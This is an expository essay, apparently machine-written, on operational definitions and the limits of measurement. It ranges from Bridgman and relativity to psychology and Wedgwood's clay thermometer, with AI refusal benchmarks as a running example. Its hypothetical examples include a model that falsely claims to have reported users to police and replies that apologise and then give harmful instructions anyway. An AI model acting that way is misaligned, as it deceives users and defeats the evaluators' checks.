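# Operational definitions and whether measurement can find more than it was designed to find

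## The question and the terms it needs

An operational definition defines a property by the procedure for measuring it. A psychologist might define anger as loudness of voice, and an AI company might define a model's harmlessness as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Such definitions turn vague words into something that other people can check. But if the designers of a test decide beforehand what the property is and how to measure it, they may be unable to learn anything from the test beyond what they already decided.

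Suppose a team writes 100 requests that an AI model ought to turn down, such as a request for a way to poison a neighbour's dog. The team defines harmlessness as the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines to fulfil. It then sends the model each request and marks each reply as a refusal or not. The model refuses 80, so it is 80 per cent harmless by the team's definition. It is less clear what else the team could learn about the model this way, and whether that could ever include something the team had not already thought to ask.

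### Operations, constructs and benchmarks

An operation is a procedure that a person can carry out and repeat, such as laying a ruler along a table or marking a reply against a written rubric. To operationalise a property is to choose an operation to measure it, as the team did when it chose to count refusals. Harmlessness is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that the makers of a test want to measure but that nobody can observe directly. The 100 requests and the marking rule together form a benchmark, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks from rulers and scales because benchmarks measure abstract constructs indirectly, without a definite metric. Whether refusals measure harmlessness is much more open to dispute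 than whether a ruler measures the length of a table.

Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe four stages in getting from a word to a number. The background concept is the loose collection of things that people mean by the word. The systematised concept is the specific formulation someone settles on, usually with an explicit definition. The measurement instruments come next, followed by the measurements. In the small case, the background concept includes everything from not insulting people to not assisting a murder. The systematised concept might be that the model gives no practical help to anyone who wants to hurt others. The instrument is the 100 requests with their marking rule, and the measurement is 80. Separating the stages helps distinguish two disputes that people tend to confuse, one about whether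 the formulation captures what they care about and the other about whether these 100 requests measure that formulation well.

Strict operationalism leaves no gap between the formulation and the instrument. The view goes back to the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). If that is right, harmlessness as the team defines it is just the refusal rate on the 100 requests. Nobody can then ask whether the requests measure harmlessness well, because there is no separate harmlessness for them to measure. People can still ask whether another test would be more useful.

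Most people who operationalise a concept believe that it is more than the measurement they use for it. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes the usual textbook account in psychology, in which a researcher cannot measure anger directly, so she measures loudness of voice or blood pressure, ideally several such signs at once, and still believes that there is a real state of anger behind them. A safety team that reports a refusal rate is normally in the same position. It counts refusals because they are easy to count, but it believes that there is more to harmlessness than refusing.

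### The argument

Spelled out, the doubt about measurement runs like this:

1. A concept means nothing beyond the operations that measure it.
2. The designers choose those operations before anyone measures anything.
3. So the designers have settled everything the concept means before the first measurement.
4. To measure is only to carry out the chosen operations and record the result.
5. So a measurement can only report what the designers settled in advance.

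Step 1 is strict operationalism. Step 2 fairly describes how people build benchmarks. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), people first define an automated benchmark's tasks, datasets and metrics, and the test then runs without direct human intervention. Step 4 depends on the unstated assumption that nobody looks at anything except the result, though the step sounds like a truism.

The problem is in step 5, where "what the designers settled" can mean a question or an answer. The designers have settled a question, namely how many of these 100 requests the model refuses under this marking rule. The definition allows any answer from 0 to 100, and the model's behaviour determines which one is correct. Similarly, someone who defines height as the reading on a tape measure does not yet know how tall anyone is. So if step 5 means that the number can never surprise the designers, it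 does not follow from the earlier steps, and it is false.

A more careful defender would retreat to a weaker conclusion, that a measurement can only yield one of the answers that the question allowed. This is harder to shake off. It does not even need step 1, since a team that thinks harmlessness is much more than refusal still gets back a number between 0 and 100. Some arithmetic gives a sense of how much that number leaves out. Each request has two possible marks, so there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns of refusal, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A score of 80 fits every way of picking 80 requests out of 100:

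$$\binom{100}{80} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{20}$$

Each of those patterns fits countless sets of actual replies. The team discards nearly all of this detail when it writes down "80". How much the loss matters depends on whether "measurement" means only the final score or also the patterns and replies that the operation produces, and on whether anybody reads them. Step 4 assumes the narrow meaning, and the argument gives no reason for doing so.

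Plato's dialogue *Meno* raises a similar doubt. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Socrates restates Meno's puzzle that a man cannot search either for what he knows, since he already has it, or for what he does not know, since he would not know what to look for. A team counting refusals can easily escape the puzzle, because it knows that it wants a count but not what the count will be. The puzzle is harder to escape when the team is looking for a kind of behaviour that has no name yet.

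### Five kinds of finding

"More than the designers put in" covers several different things, and the argument threatens some of them much more than others.

The simplest is *an unexpected value*. The team expected 95 refusals and got 80. If the model refused requests like these 95 per cent of the time in the long run, and each reply were independent of the rest, a score of 80 or lower would turn up less than once in a million runs. (A score of 92 or lower would turn up about one time in eight, so a small shortfall could easily be chance.) Physicists often get unexpected values. The title of Bokulich and Bocchi's *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* comes from a joke that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn passed on, a "law" that no experiment gives quite the expected number. One of their examples is the speed of light, for which two methods gave conflicting values in the 1920s even though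 the operations were settled. A method with a rotating mirror gave 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, while a method with electric waves along a wire gave 299,700, give or take 30.

An unexpected value can also lead to a discovery. Astronomers found Neptune because the observed orbit of Uranus no longer agreed well enough with Newton's theory, even though the procedure for recording Uranus's position was not designed to detect another planet. But their theory predicted positions precisely enough that a small mismatch needed explaining. The team that got 80 refusals had only a hunch that it would get 95, so its mismatch doesn't suggest any particular explanation.

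The team might also find *an unexpected relation* between quantities that it measures separately. Suppose it writes another 100 requests, all innocent, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. It runs both sets on a dozen models and finds that the models that refuse the most harmful requests also refuse the most innocent ones. Neither definition contains the other, so the team could not have derived this result from the definitions alone. Even a strict operationalist can accept the result by treating the two refusal rates as separate concepts and reporting that they rise together. She would find it harder to explain, because the natural explanation is that both rates reflect some general caution in the models, and neither operation defines general caution.

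Sometimes the team discovers a flaw in the test itself, which does not measure what they intended. Someone rereads the 80 refusals and notices that 15 of them open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway. The marking rule counted them as refusals because it checked only the opening words. This is a failure of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon its makers intend. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make a similar point when they write that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve actual harm. The team can discover the flaw only if it means more by harmlessness than the refusal rate. If the word means only that rate, the 15 responses count as refusals and the test missed nothing. A strict operationalist could still object if someone had misapplied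 the marking rule, but here they applied it exactly as written.

Worse for the designers, they may discover *that the supposed target is several things, or nothing*. Suppose half of the requests concern violence and half concern fraud. One model refuses all 50 of the violent requests and 30 of the fraudulent ones, and another does the reverse. Both score 80, but calling them equally harmless would be a poor guide to how either behaves. If many models differ in this way, the team has been averaging two properties under one name. If instead the ranking of the models changes every time the team rewords the requests without changing their meaning, there may be no stable trait for the scores to reflect, though the team would want to try many rewordings, and probably a better test, before concluding that.

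Memory is a well-known example in psychology of a target that split. In Sutton's (2025) interview *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, the philosopher Uljana Feest describes how this happened. Under certain conditions, people did badly on ordinary tests of recall and recognition but well on priming tests, which detect the influence of an earlier experience without asking anyone to remember it. Researchers took this mismatch as a reason to posit a distinct kind of memory, called implicit memory. An unexpected relation between two tests therefore led them to divide what they had been calling memory, and also to a property that was new to them. Although these kinds of finding are separate in principle, one often leads to another in practice.

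A fixed test has the most trouble finding *a property that nobody had named*. A reader of the 80 refusals notices that in 30 of them the model claims to have reported the user to the police, which it has no means of doing. The team never thought to ask about invented police reports, and the marking rule counts each one as an ordinary refusal, so the score is 80 with or without the habit. A person could find the habit by reading the replies, if she has enough ideas from outside the test to recognise invented reports as worth naming. People plainly manage this kind of recognition, which Meno's puzzle makes look impossible, but it is not part of the operation that the team defined. Few designers of safety tests plan for it either. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 cover only risks that people already know and understand, and two look for entirely unforeseen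 behaviour.

### Two meanings of "pre-existing"

The doubt can also be stated as the claim that a test finds only pre-existing attributes, but "pre-existing" is ambiguous. It can mean that an attribute exists before the test or that the designers already have it in mind, and neither implies the other. Neptune existed long before anyone thought of it, whereas Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, never existed. Like Neptune, the model's habit of inventing police reports existed before anyone thought of it. A single trait of harmlessness may turn out not to exist, like Vulcan, if the scores for violence and fraud keep diverging.

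"Pre-existing" could mean existing before the test or already in the designers' minds. In the first sense, the claim doesn't describe much of a limitation, since discovering something usually means finding what was already there. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* even reports an influential definition, by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which an instrument is valid for measuring a construct only if the construct exists and variations in it cause variations in the measured responses. In the second sense, the claim is alarming, because it rules out ever finding a property that nobody had named. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because the model could have had the habit before the test without anybody having thought of it.

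The mild claim also has critics. In *Measuring the non-existent*, Zhao objects that the popular theories of measurement start by assuming that the entity exists, and proposes starting with validation in practice and positing objective existence only afterwards. A team that followed this advice would compare its refusal scores with other tests and check how they hold up in actual use before saying that harmlessness is something models have. Neither meaning neatly covers a further case. If the company trains its next model on the same 100 requests, that model may acquire a tendency to refuse exactly those requests and few others. The designers had refusal in mind, but this tendency did not exist until they built the test.

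## Physicists and psychologists define concepts by operations, 1923 to 1959

### Why Bridgman wrote the book

Step 1 of the argument comes from Percy Bridgman, who spent most of his career doing experiments. In a laboratory at Harvard, he studied how materials behave under very high pressure. Lindh (1946) said in *Award ceremony speech*, the address at Bridgman's Nobel Prize ceremony, that earlier experimenters had been unable to get past about 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, or roughly 3,000 times ordinary air pressure. Bridgman reached 100,000, and in some experiments more than 400,000, after he happened on a seal that tightened as the pressure rose.

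Bridgman then had to measure the pressures he had reached. The most direct way to measure pressure is to let the fluid push on a loose piston of known area and measure the force needed to hold the piston still. Kemble and Birch (1970), in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, report that the piston gauge he built in 1911 worked up to 13,000 atmospheres. He also used a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance rises with pressure. The physicist Lisell had found that this rise is linear up to about 4,200 atmospheres. Bridgman compared the coil with his piston gauge and found that the rise stays linear to at least 12,000 atmospheres. These methods broke down at much higher pressures, so he needed others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this predicament set him thinking about concepts that nobody has a way to measure.

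Kemble and Birch give more weight to Bridgman's teaching. In 1914, after a colleague died, he took over two advanced courses in electrodynamics, the theory of electric and magnetic fields, and was distressed by how obscure its basic ideas were. The courses also led him to Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein had shown in 1905 that physicists had never settled what "simultaneous" means for events far apart, though they had relied on the word since Newton. Bridgman considered this more an embarrassment for other physicists than a triumph for Einstein. He used a half-year sabbatical to write down how physicists could avoid similar mistakes.

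### Judging whether two distant events are simultaneous

Einstein (1920), in *Relativity*, a book for general readers, explains the problem with two bolts of lightning that strike a railway line at distant places, A and B. Someone asserts that they struck at the same moment. Einstein asks what this means, and refuses to accept that it means anything to a physicist until there is a way to find out whether it is true. The method he settles on has three steps:

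1. Measure the track from A to B and mark the midpoint, M.
2. Station an observer at M with two mirrors set at right angles, so that she can see both places at once.
3. If the two flashes reach her together, the strikes were simultaneous. If one flash reaches her first, that strike happened first.

The method works only if light takes as long to travel from A to M as from B to M, and checking this would require a way to compare times at distant places, which is what the method was supposed to provide. Einstein answers that the equal travel times are a stipulation he makes of his own free will in order to have a definition, not a hypothesis about light.

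Now suppose that a long train is moving along the track from A towards B. A passenger sits at the middle of the stretch of train between the two strikes, so she is level with M when the lightning strikes, as judged from the embankment. She is moving towards the light from B and away from the light from A, so B's flash reaches her first. If each strike is a distance $d$ from M, the train's speed is $v$ and the speed of light is $c$, people on the embankment calculate the gap between the two arrivals as

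$$\frac{d}{c-v}-\frac{d}{c+v}=\frac{2dv}{c^2-v^2}$$

For strikes three kilometres apart and a train moving at 30 metres per second, the gap is about a trillionth of a second, too short for anyone to have noticed the problem on a railway. The passenger is at the midpoint of her own stretch of train, so if she applies the same three steps, she has to conclude that the strike at B came first. The observer on the embankment concludes that the strikes were simultaneous, and neither has made a mistake.

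In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that physicists before Einstein had treated simultaneity as a relation only between two events. If they had asked how anyone judges it, he thought, they would have noticed that the procedure includes an observer and allowed that the answer might depend on how the observer moves. He claimed that the effect of motion on simultaneity would then not have shocked them, but not that they could have worked out its size this way.

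Even this modest claim gives the method somewhat too much credit. A nineteenth-century physicist could have accepted the three steps and still told the passenger to correct for her motion, on the grounds that light travels at a fixed speed relative to the embankment, not the train. Her corrected answer would have matched the one obtained on the embankment. Einstein left out the correction because doing so removes a conflict between the law that light always travels at the same speed and the principle that the laws of nature are the same for everyone in steady motion. Operational analysis could have shown physicists that they were assuming something about distant events, but they also needed experiments and a theory to know that they should drop the assumption.

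### Length, from a ruler to the stars

Bridgman's main example is length, which he chose because it seems simple. To measure a house, a surveyor lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod so that it starts at the mark, and repeats this until she reaches the end of the house, counting the rod lengths. She has to watch the rod's temperature, and correct for its sagging under its own weight if she holds it upright. In principle she should also specify how fast she moves the rod. She leaves this out because experience suggests that it makes no difference, though a more accurate experiment might someday show that it does.

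For a moving street car, the naive procedure is to climb aboard with the rod and do the same thing. Bridgman asks whether it matters if the surveyor jumps on from behind or lets the car pick her up from in front, and answers that only experiment can tell. Nobody can climb aboard a star or a particle in a cathode-ray tube, however, so for fast bodies Einstein used another operation. Observers with synchronised clocks stand all along the path. The two who find themselves level with the ends of the body at an agreed moment mark their positions, and someone then measures the distance between the marks with a rod. Since "an agreed moment" depends on the test for simultaneity, so does this kind of length. For a body whose length at rest is $L_0$, Einstein's theory gives

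$$L = L_0\sqrt{1-\frac{v^2}{c^2}}$$

Measured from the street, a ten-metre street car moving at ten metres per second is shorter by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus. At six tenths of the speed of light it would be eight metres long, but the surveyor on board would still measure ten.

The operations change again for very large and very small things, and each change brings in new assumptions.

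| Object | Operation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A house | Lay a rod end to end and count | The rod keeps its length when someone moves it |
| A large piece of land | Tape one base line, sight distant points from its ends and calculate from the angles | Light travels in straight lines that obey Euclid's geometry |
| A remote star | Compare its brightness and spectrum with those of nearer stars | A pattern found among near stars also holds far away |
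| Layers of atoms in a crystal | Put X-ray readings into an equation | The wave theory of light is correct at that scale |

Bridgman thought that the concept of length nearly loses its meaning when applied to the diameter of an electron. Physicists calculated the diameter by assuming that the equations for electric fields hold at that scale, but checking those equations would require measuring lengths at that scale.

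Bridgman concluded that two different sets of operations define two different concepts, and that strictly each should have its own name. Saying that a star is 100,000 light years away is therefore a different kind of statement from saying that a goalpost is 100 metres away. The philosopher Carl Hempel later complained that this rule multiplies concepts without end. Bridgman let physicists keep using one name only if the operations gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be carried out. Even then he regarded the shared name as a convenience. More accurate instruments might one day reveal a difference between the numbers, and he wanted physicists to remember where they had switched from one set of operations to the other.

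*Operationism again* objects that agreement between two operations means little unless some concept connects them. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly might both read 37. A single match would not satisfy Bridgman, who required agreement throughout the range where both operations work. The match would also disappear if the tape were marked in centimetres, since 37 inches is 94 centimetres. Tape and light beams, by contrast, agree because the surveyor measures her base line with the tape before she sights anything. But this reply relies on knowing how the two procedures are connected, and it is hard to explain the connection without mentioning the distance that both measure. The objection therefore has some force against someone who says that "distance" is only a convenient label.

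### Room for discovery, and its price

Bridgman meant the strict rule to keep physics open to surprises. The first heading in his opening chapter is "New Kinds of Experience Always Possible", and under it he tells physicists to expect facts of an entirely different character whenever they push experiments into new territory. He says that no principle laid down in advance can limit what they will find. He wanted concepts that would not need repair when such facts arrived. Newton had defined absolute time by its properties, as something that flows evenly without regard to anything external, and this committed physicists to the existence of something with those properties. Defining a concept by operations involves no such commitment, so no later experiment can invalidate the concept.

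Bridgman expected that experiments would keep surprising physicists but that their way of forming concepts would stay fixed. He hoped physicists would understand their concepts so thoroughly that another upheaval like Einstein's would be "forever impossible", and he thought that needing one would be a reproach to physics.

Bridgman openly accepted the consequence that a concept has no meaning where no operation can be carried out. He wrote that physicists strictly cannot make statements about regions where no experiment has been done, and that when they do, they are extrapolating by convention. He also borrowed an example from the mathematician William Clifford, who had wondered whether everything might change size together as the solar system moves through space. Measuring rods would change too, so no operation could detect the change, and Bridgman concluded that the question is meaningless.

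Clifford's question is an easy case, because the definition of length guarantees that no ruler can answer it. A harder one is whether space obeys Euclid's geometry over distances of 100,000 light years. Bridgman felt that this question was important and was dissatisfied that he could see no way to give it a meaning. Cosmologists have since tested the geometry of space over far greater distances by measuring the apparent size of patches in the faint radiation left over from the early universe. On Bridgman's strictest wording, their question had no meaning until they had an operation for answering it, which makes it hard to say what they were trying to find out when they looked for that operation.

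He sometimes used a looser test, that a question has meaning if it is possible to find operations that would answer it. By this test the question about geometry had a meaning all along, but nobody in 1927 could have known that, because nobody knew which operations later physicists would invent. The looser test leaves room for discovery, but nobody can reliably use it to decide in advance which questions to drop.

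### What operational definitions leave open

The view allows for unexpected values. Physicists had long agreed on what pressure is when Bridgman measured the pressure at which mercury melts at 0 °C. He got 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre and used the figure to calibrate his other gauges, so it affected all the compression measurements he made with the manganin coil. Kemble and Birch cite a 1963 measurement, made with much more elaborate apparatus, that gave 7,715.6. Although physicists agreed on the definition, they still had to measure the value, and for half a century they used one that was about one per cent too low.

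Operational definitions also allow experimenters to discover unexpected relations, provided that each quantity keeps its own operation and people continue to perform both operations to test whether they agree. The straight line between the coil's resistance and the piston's pressure was a discovery, because the two instruments could be read independently and the line might have bent at 5,000. An experimenter who uses the coil as her gauge assumes this line whenever she reads a pressure. If she also defined pressure as what the coil indicates, the line would be true by definition and no reading of the coil could count against it. Likewise, if mercury's value of 7,640 had been part of the definition of pressure, the 1963 measurement could not have corrected it.

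A relation between two familiar quantities can also reveal something that nobody was looking for. As an experimenter squeezes a solid, its volume normally shrinks smoothly, and a sudden jump can mean that the solid has changed into another form. According to Kemble and Birch, Bridgman's experiments turned up forms that nobody had suspected or could have predicted in one substance after another. The most popular was "hot ice". The definitions of pressure and volume include nothing about kinds of ice. But Bridgman could interpret what he saw because he already knew that solids can take more than one form, and that knowledge did not come from the operations either.

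### Psychologists take up the idea

Psychologists had a version of the idea four years before Bridgman's book. The US Army had given intelligence tests to its recruits during the First World War, and the results started a public quarrel. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in *The New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he warned that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales. The next year the same magazine published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, in which the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test."

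Boring offered this definition as the only rigorous place to start, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", though people often quote it as if it ended the discussion. He hoped to calm the quarrel by claiming less. If intelligence is only what the tests test, a low score does not sum up a person's whole mind, and Boring mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored badly. Psychologists had believed that tested intelligence stops growing at about sixteen, and Boring was pleased to report that the army's results had unexpectedly moved the age to about fourteen. Newspaper readers were alarmed to belong to "a nation of fourteen-year-olds", but Boring pointed out that nobody worries that height stops increasing at twenty.

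An intelligence test of the time was a battery of smaller tests, of arithmetic for example, or of how words relate to one another. Boring's most interesting result was that these smaller tests agreed with one another less closely than whole batteries did. He explained this by supposing that each small test draws partly on a special ability and partly on a common factor, and that the special abilities roughly cancel out in the total score. He called the common factor intelligence, and a little later wrote that there is no such thing as a test for pure intelligence. That makes sense for a common factor, but it does not fit his starting definition of intelligence as what the tests test, since what the tests test cannot be something that no test tests purely. Within two pages, Boring had gone from defining intelligence by the score to inferring something behind the score. Had he kept to the definition,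 he could have reported the correlations but not explained them, and nobody could have asked whether the tests measure intelligence well. The philosopher Donald Gillies later made this last objection against strict operationalism in general.

His standard for using one name was also much looser than Bridgman's. He treated two intelligence tests as tests of one thing because they put people in approximately the same order. If measurements of fields by rod and by theodolite had differed as often as people's results on the two tests did, Bridgman would have insisted on two words.

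Boring's student S. S. Stevens turned the idea into a programme. In two papers of 1935, he promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions" in psychology, which is close to what Bridgman had hoped for in physics. Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, found from letters and drafts in the university's archives that Boring had supplied the most sweeping sentences, including this one. Stevens wanted psychologists to define every concept by public, repeatable operations, so that they would stop talking past one another about "experience" and "sensation". He thought all such operations come down to discrimination, or telling things apart. Douglas McGregor, another of Boring's students, illustrated this with length by saying that an object is ten centimetres long when an observer can detect no difference between it and ten centimetres of the scale.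 In the same way, a psychologist who studies colour can find out which reds a person is able to tell apart without asking what red looks like to him, and so treat him as one more measuring instrument. This would put psychology on the same footing as physics, which Stevens and Boring wanted most.

B. F. Skinner, who had been a graduate student in the same department, instead used Bridgman's idea of operational definition to rid psychology of words like "involuntary" and "unconscious", and defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. When he read Stevens's papers, he objected that anyone who studied behaviour without preconceptions would not get to discrimination for a long time. Verhaegh concludes that the Harvard psychologists mostly used the doctrine to defend approaches they already had. Each of them chose operations that suited his own school, which is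 evidence for the worry that people who design a measurement get out of it what they put in.

Yet Skinner's operations still told him something he had not put in. He recorded how much food hungry rats had eaten at each point during a two-hour meal, and found that the amount followed

$$N = Kt^n$$

where $N$ is the food eaten by time $t$, and $K$ and $n$ are constants. The exponent $n$ stayed between 0.67 and 0.71 even when he changed the rat or the size of the pieces of food. With an exponent of 0.7, a rat that ate ten grams in the first hour would eat only about six more in the second. Skinner had decided beforehand to look at behaviour and ignore the rat's feelings and nerves, but this decision did not contain the equation, let alone the steadiness of the exponent.

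Edward Tolman, who studied problem solving in rats at the University of California, Berkeley, had a more practical aim. He measured hunger by the time since an animal's last feeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not deny that hunger is a feeling, and hunger was not his main subject. He needed a way to control it while he studied other things. This is partly why the philosopher Uljana Feest later read him as choosing a way to measure hunger rather than defining what the word means.

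Tolman's measure of hunger, hours without food, differs from the others because the experimenter sets it. If she decides that a rat will go 24 hours without food, she learns nothing from the number 24 itself. She can only discover relations, such as whether rats solve a maze faster after 24 hours than after 12. Suppose one rat ignores a full dish after 24 hours without food. On a strict reading of the definition, it is exactly as hungry as the other rats in its group. Tolman could say that it is probably ill, because he believed hunger was a feeling that hours without food measure only roughly.

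### Bridgman's retreat

Bridgman disliked how psychologists used his idea. They wanted operations in order to keep private experience out of science, which he thought was exactly the wrong thing to do. In a 1936 letter he called Stevens's version "just plain twisted" and said he had washed his hands of him. By 1938 he also admitted that his most famous sentence, which called a concept synonymous with its operations, went too far when taken out of context. In a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner wrote more bluntly that the formula "cannot be taken literally" and that nobody had found a satisfactory replacement.

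In 1953 Bridgman spoke at a symposium on operationalism held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. After listening to the other papers, he felt that he had only a historical connection with the subject. "I feel that I have created a Frankenstein," he told the audience, adding that he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma. He had in mind something simpler, a habit of checking what one actually does when one uses a word. He also conceded that he had never properly analysed what makes an operation suitable, the question Stevens and Skinner had disagreed about.

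Bridgman's last concession, in 1959, went further. Looking back on the book after three decades, he found it incomprehensible that he had ever expected to rule out "the possibility of a bright new idea against which I would be defenseless" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He was giving up the hope that careful attention to operations could make another Einstein unnecessary. A physicist before 1905 who had listed every method of timing distant events might well have noticed that something was missing, but she would still have had to think of comparing the flashes from the midpoint and then of accepting the passenger's answer without correcting it.

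## The case that operational definitions close off discovery, 1937 to 1972

By 1959, when Bridgman gave up hope of ruling out surprises, critics had been arguing for two decades that scientists who followed his original rule would discover less. In the encyclopedia entry *Bridgman, Percy William*, Schlesinger (1967) reports that some people thought the rule "could stifle creative inquiry". The simplest argument for this view concerns instruments that give wrong readings.

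### Whether a thermometer can be wrong

Suppose someone defines temperature as the height of water in a sealed glass tube. Water shrinks as it cools to about 4 °C, then expands until it freezes. If a room cools from 8 °C to 0 °C by an ordinary thermometer, the water in the tube falls and then rises almost exactly to its starting height. By the definition, the room has become colder, then warmer, and ended at almost the same temperature as it started, but most people would say that the water thermometer is wrong.

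A strict operationalist cannot say this, because a method that defines its own concept is valid by convention, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Gillies's 1972 argument. L. J. Russell had made a similar point in a 1928 review of Bridgman's book. According to Schlesinger's *Operationalism* (1967), Russell observed that scientists call some operations better than others, and that they can do so only by comparing them with something beyond the operations.

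A strict operationalist can object to a cracked tube or a misread scale, but never to an operation carried out perfectly. She might answer that she does not need to call such an operation wrong. Mercury, alcohol and air, unlike water near freezing, expand roughly in proportion to one another and fit simple laws. She can therefore call the height of the water an uninteresting quantity and switch to mercury because it is more useful. She would end up with the same thermometer as everyone else, so the objection looks like a dispute about words.

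The difference matters more if nobody has a mercury thermometer yet. The water tube gives the same reading in a bucket of water at what we would call 8 °C as in an equal bucket at 0 °C. When the two are mixed, the water settles at about 4 °C, where the tube gives its lowest reading. Someone who believes that temperature is more than the reading would suspect the tube. A strict operationalist would have to record a new law of nature, that two buckets of equally warm water become colder when mixed. This law is true as she defines her terms, so she has little reason to look for another instrument.

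The best reply to Gillies comes from Hasok Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article. Measuring is only one way people use a concept, so they can judge an operation by how well it fits the other uses. People knew long before thermometers that fire warms things, and that a hot object and a cold one approach the same temperature when they touch. A mercury tube fits these facts, but a water tube near freezing does not. This reply works, but it gives up strict operationalism, because "temperature" now means more than any reading. Psychologists of the 1950s took the same step when they asked about construct validity. Gillies's objection therefore does not count against a scientist who operationalises temperature with a mercury tube without claiming that temperature is nothing more than the reading.

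### One concept or many

In *A Critique of Operationalism in Physics*, the physicist Lindsay (1937) writes that under Bridgman's rule, the pressure of a gas has no meaning until somebody describes an apparatus, such as glass and rubber tubing with some mercury, and the steps that lead to a pointer reading. A different apparatus would measure a different concept. Lindsay objects that isolating concepts like this "would defeat the very aim of physical science", which is to describe experience with as few concepts as possible.

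The law for a thin gas shows what he was worried about:

$$pV = nRT$$

Here $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $T$ the temperature, $n$ the amount of gas and $R$ a constant. A laboratory with three kinds of pressure gauge, two ways of measuring volume and four kinds of thermometer would have 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 laws instead of one, with no explanation of why they all have the same form.

Carl Hempel, who criticised operationalism in 1954 and again in 1966, used the term "systematic import" for what operational definitions leave out, which is a concept's usefulness in stating laws. He pictured science as a net in which concepts are the knots and laws are the threads between them. He also thought that scientists often have to change their original operations. According to Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, course notes on Hempel's 1966 book, he argued that new laws sometimes show that those operations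 were only approximately right.

Platinum thermometers illustrate this. As Wilson explains in *A Note on Operationism*, philosophers often bring them up against the view that observations can fully define scientific terms. Mercury freezes at −39 °C and boils at 357 °C, so physicists need something else outside that range, and the electrical resistance of a platinum wire rises with temperature. Suppose a physicist marks the wire's resistance in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and assumes that it rises in a straight line. Her wire will read about 50.4 when a gas thermometer reads 50, and only about 382 when the gas thermometer reads 400. Physicists did not announce a second kind of temperature. They replaced the straight line with a slight curve,

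$$R = R_0(1 + At + Bt^2)$$

where $R$ is now the resistance at temperature $t$, $R_0$ is the resistance at 0 °C, and $A$ and $B$ are constants, with $B$ small and negative.

Sometimes scientists have to replace the original definition altogether. Until 1960 they defined the second as 1/86,400 of an average day, so by definition an average day could not get longer. But astronomers had noticed that the Sun, the Moon and the planets all seemed to be slightly ahead of their predicted positions. Either these bodies were all speeding up in step, or the Earth was turning more slowly. Astronomers concluded that the day was lengthening by about two milliseconds a century, although the definition of the second ruled this out. Scientists then redefined the second, first by the Earth's orbit and later by the radiation of caesium atoms. Under the old definition they could still have recorded every observation,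 but they would have had to describe the Earth's slowing as an acceleration of all the other bodies.

Bridgman answered the charge of splintering science by saying that nobody should assume two operations measure the same thing until somebody has shown that they do. This is a good answer, because saying that a mercury tube and a platinum wire both measure temperature implies that the expansion of a liquid and the resistance of a metal vary together, which might be false. According to the Michigan Tech notes, Hempel made the same point, that requiring two operations to agree implies an empirical generalisation. A physicist who gives each reading its own name is more likely to check that generalisation, and would have quickly caught the problem with the water tube. Physicists shouldn't stop at 24 gas laws, but they can use them as a list of things to test.

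### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

Chang goes further than Bridgman's answer. He argues that well-defined operations are the safest way to extend a concept into new territory, and his example is the English potter Josiah Wedgwood. Wedgwood's kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass, so no existing thermometer worked in them. In 1782 the Royal Society heard his proposal for a new one, *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer*. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) explains how it worked:

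1. Mould a piece of clay to fit the widest part of the gap in a brass gauge. An unheated piece reads zero.
2. Put the clay in the kiln, where it shrinks.
3. Slide the clay into the gap again. It now fits at a narrower point, and the scale engraved there gives the temperature.

Wedgwood set the zero of his scale at red heat and assumed that above it the clay shrank in proportion to temperature. He had made a new scale where the old operations could not be carried out, as Bridgman would later recommend. But two years later, in *An Attempt to compare and connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, he complained that his thermometer "stands in a detached state, not connected with any other".

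To connect it, he used a piece of silver. Silver expands when it is hot, and he could measure the expansion both at temperatures that mercury could reach and at temperatures where the clay had begun to shrink. Lecture notes from NYU on Chang's book about the history of temperature give the result, that one degree on the clay scale equals 130 degrees Fahrenheit. With red heat at about 1,077 °F, a clay reading of $W$ therefore converts to

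$$F = 1077 + 130W$$

| Event | Clay scale | Fahrenheit, by Wedgwood's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Red heat visible in daylight | 0 | 1,077 |
| Silver melts | 28 | 4,717 |
| Iron is hot enough to weld | 90 | 12,777 |
| Cast iron melts | 130 | 17,977 |
| Greatest heat of his air furnace | 160 | 21,877 |

The last figure is more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Silver actually melts at about 1,763 °F.

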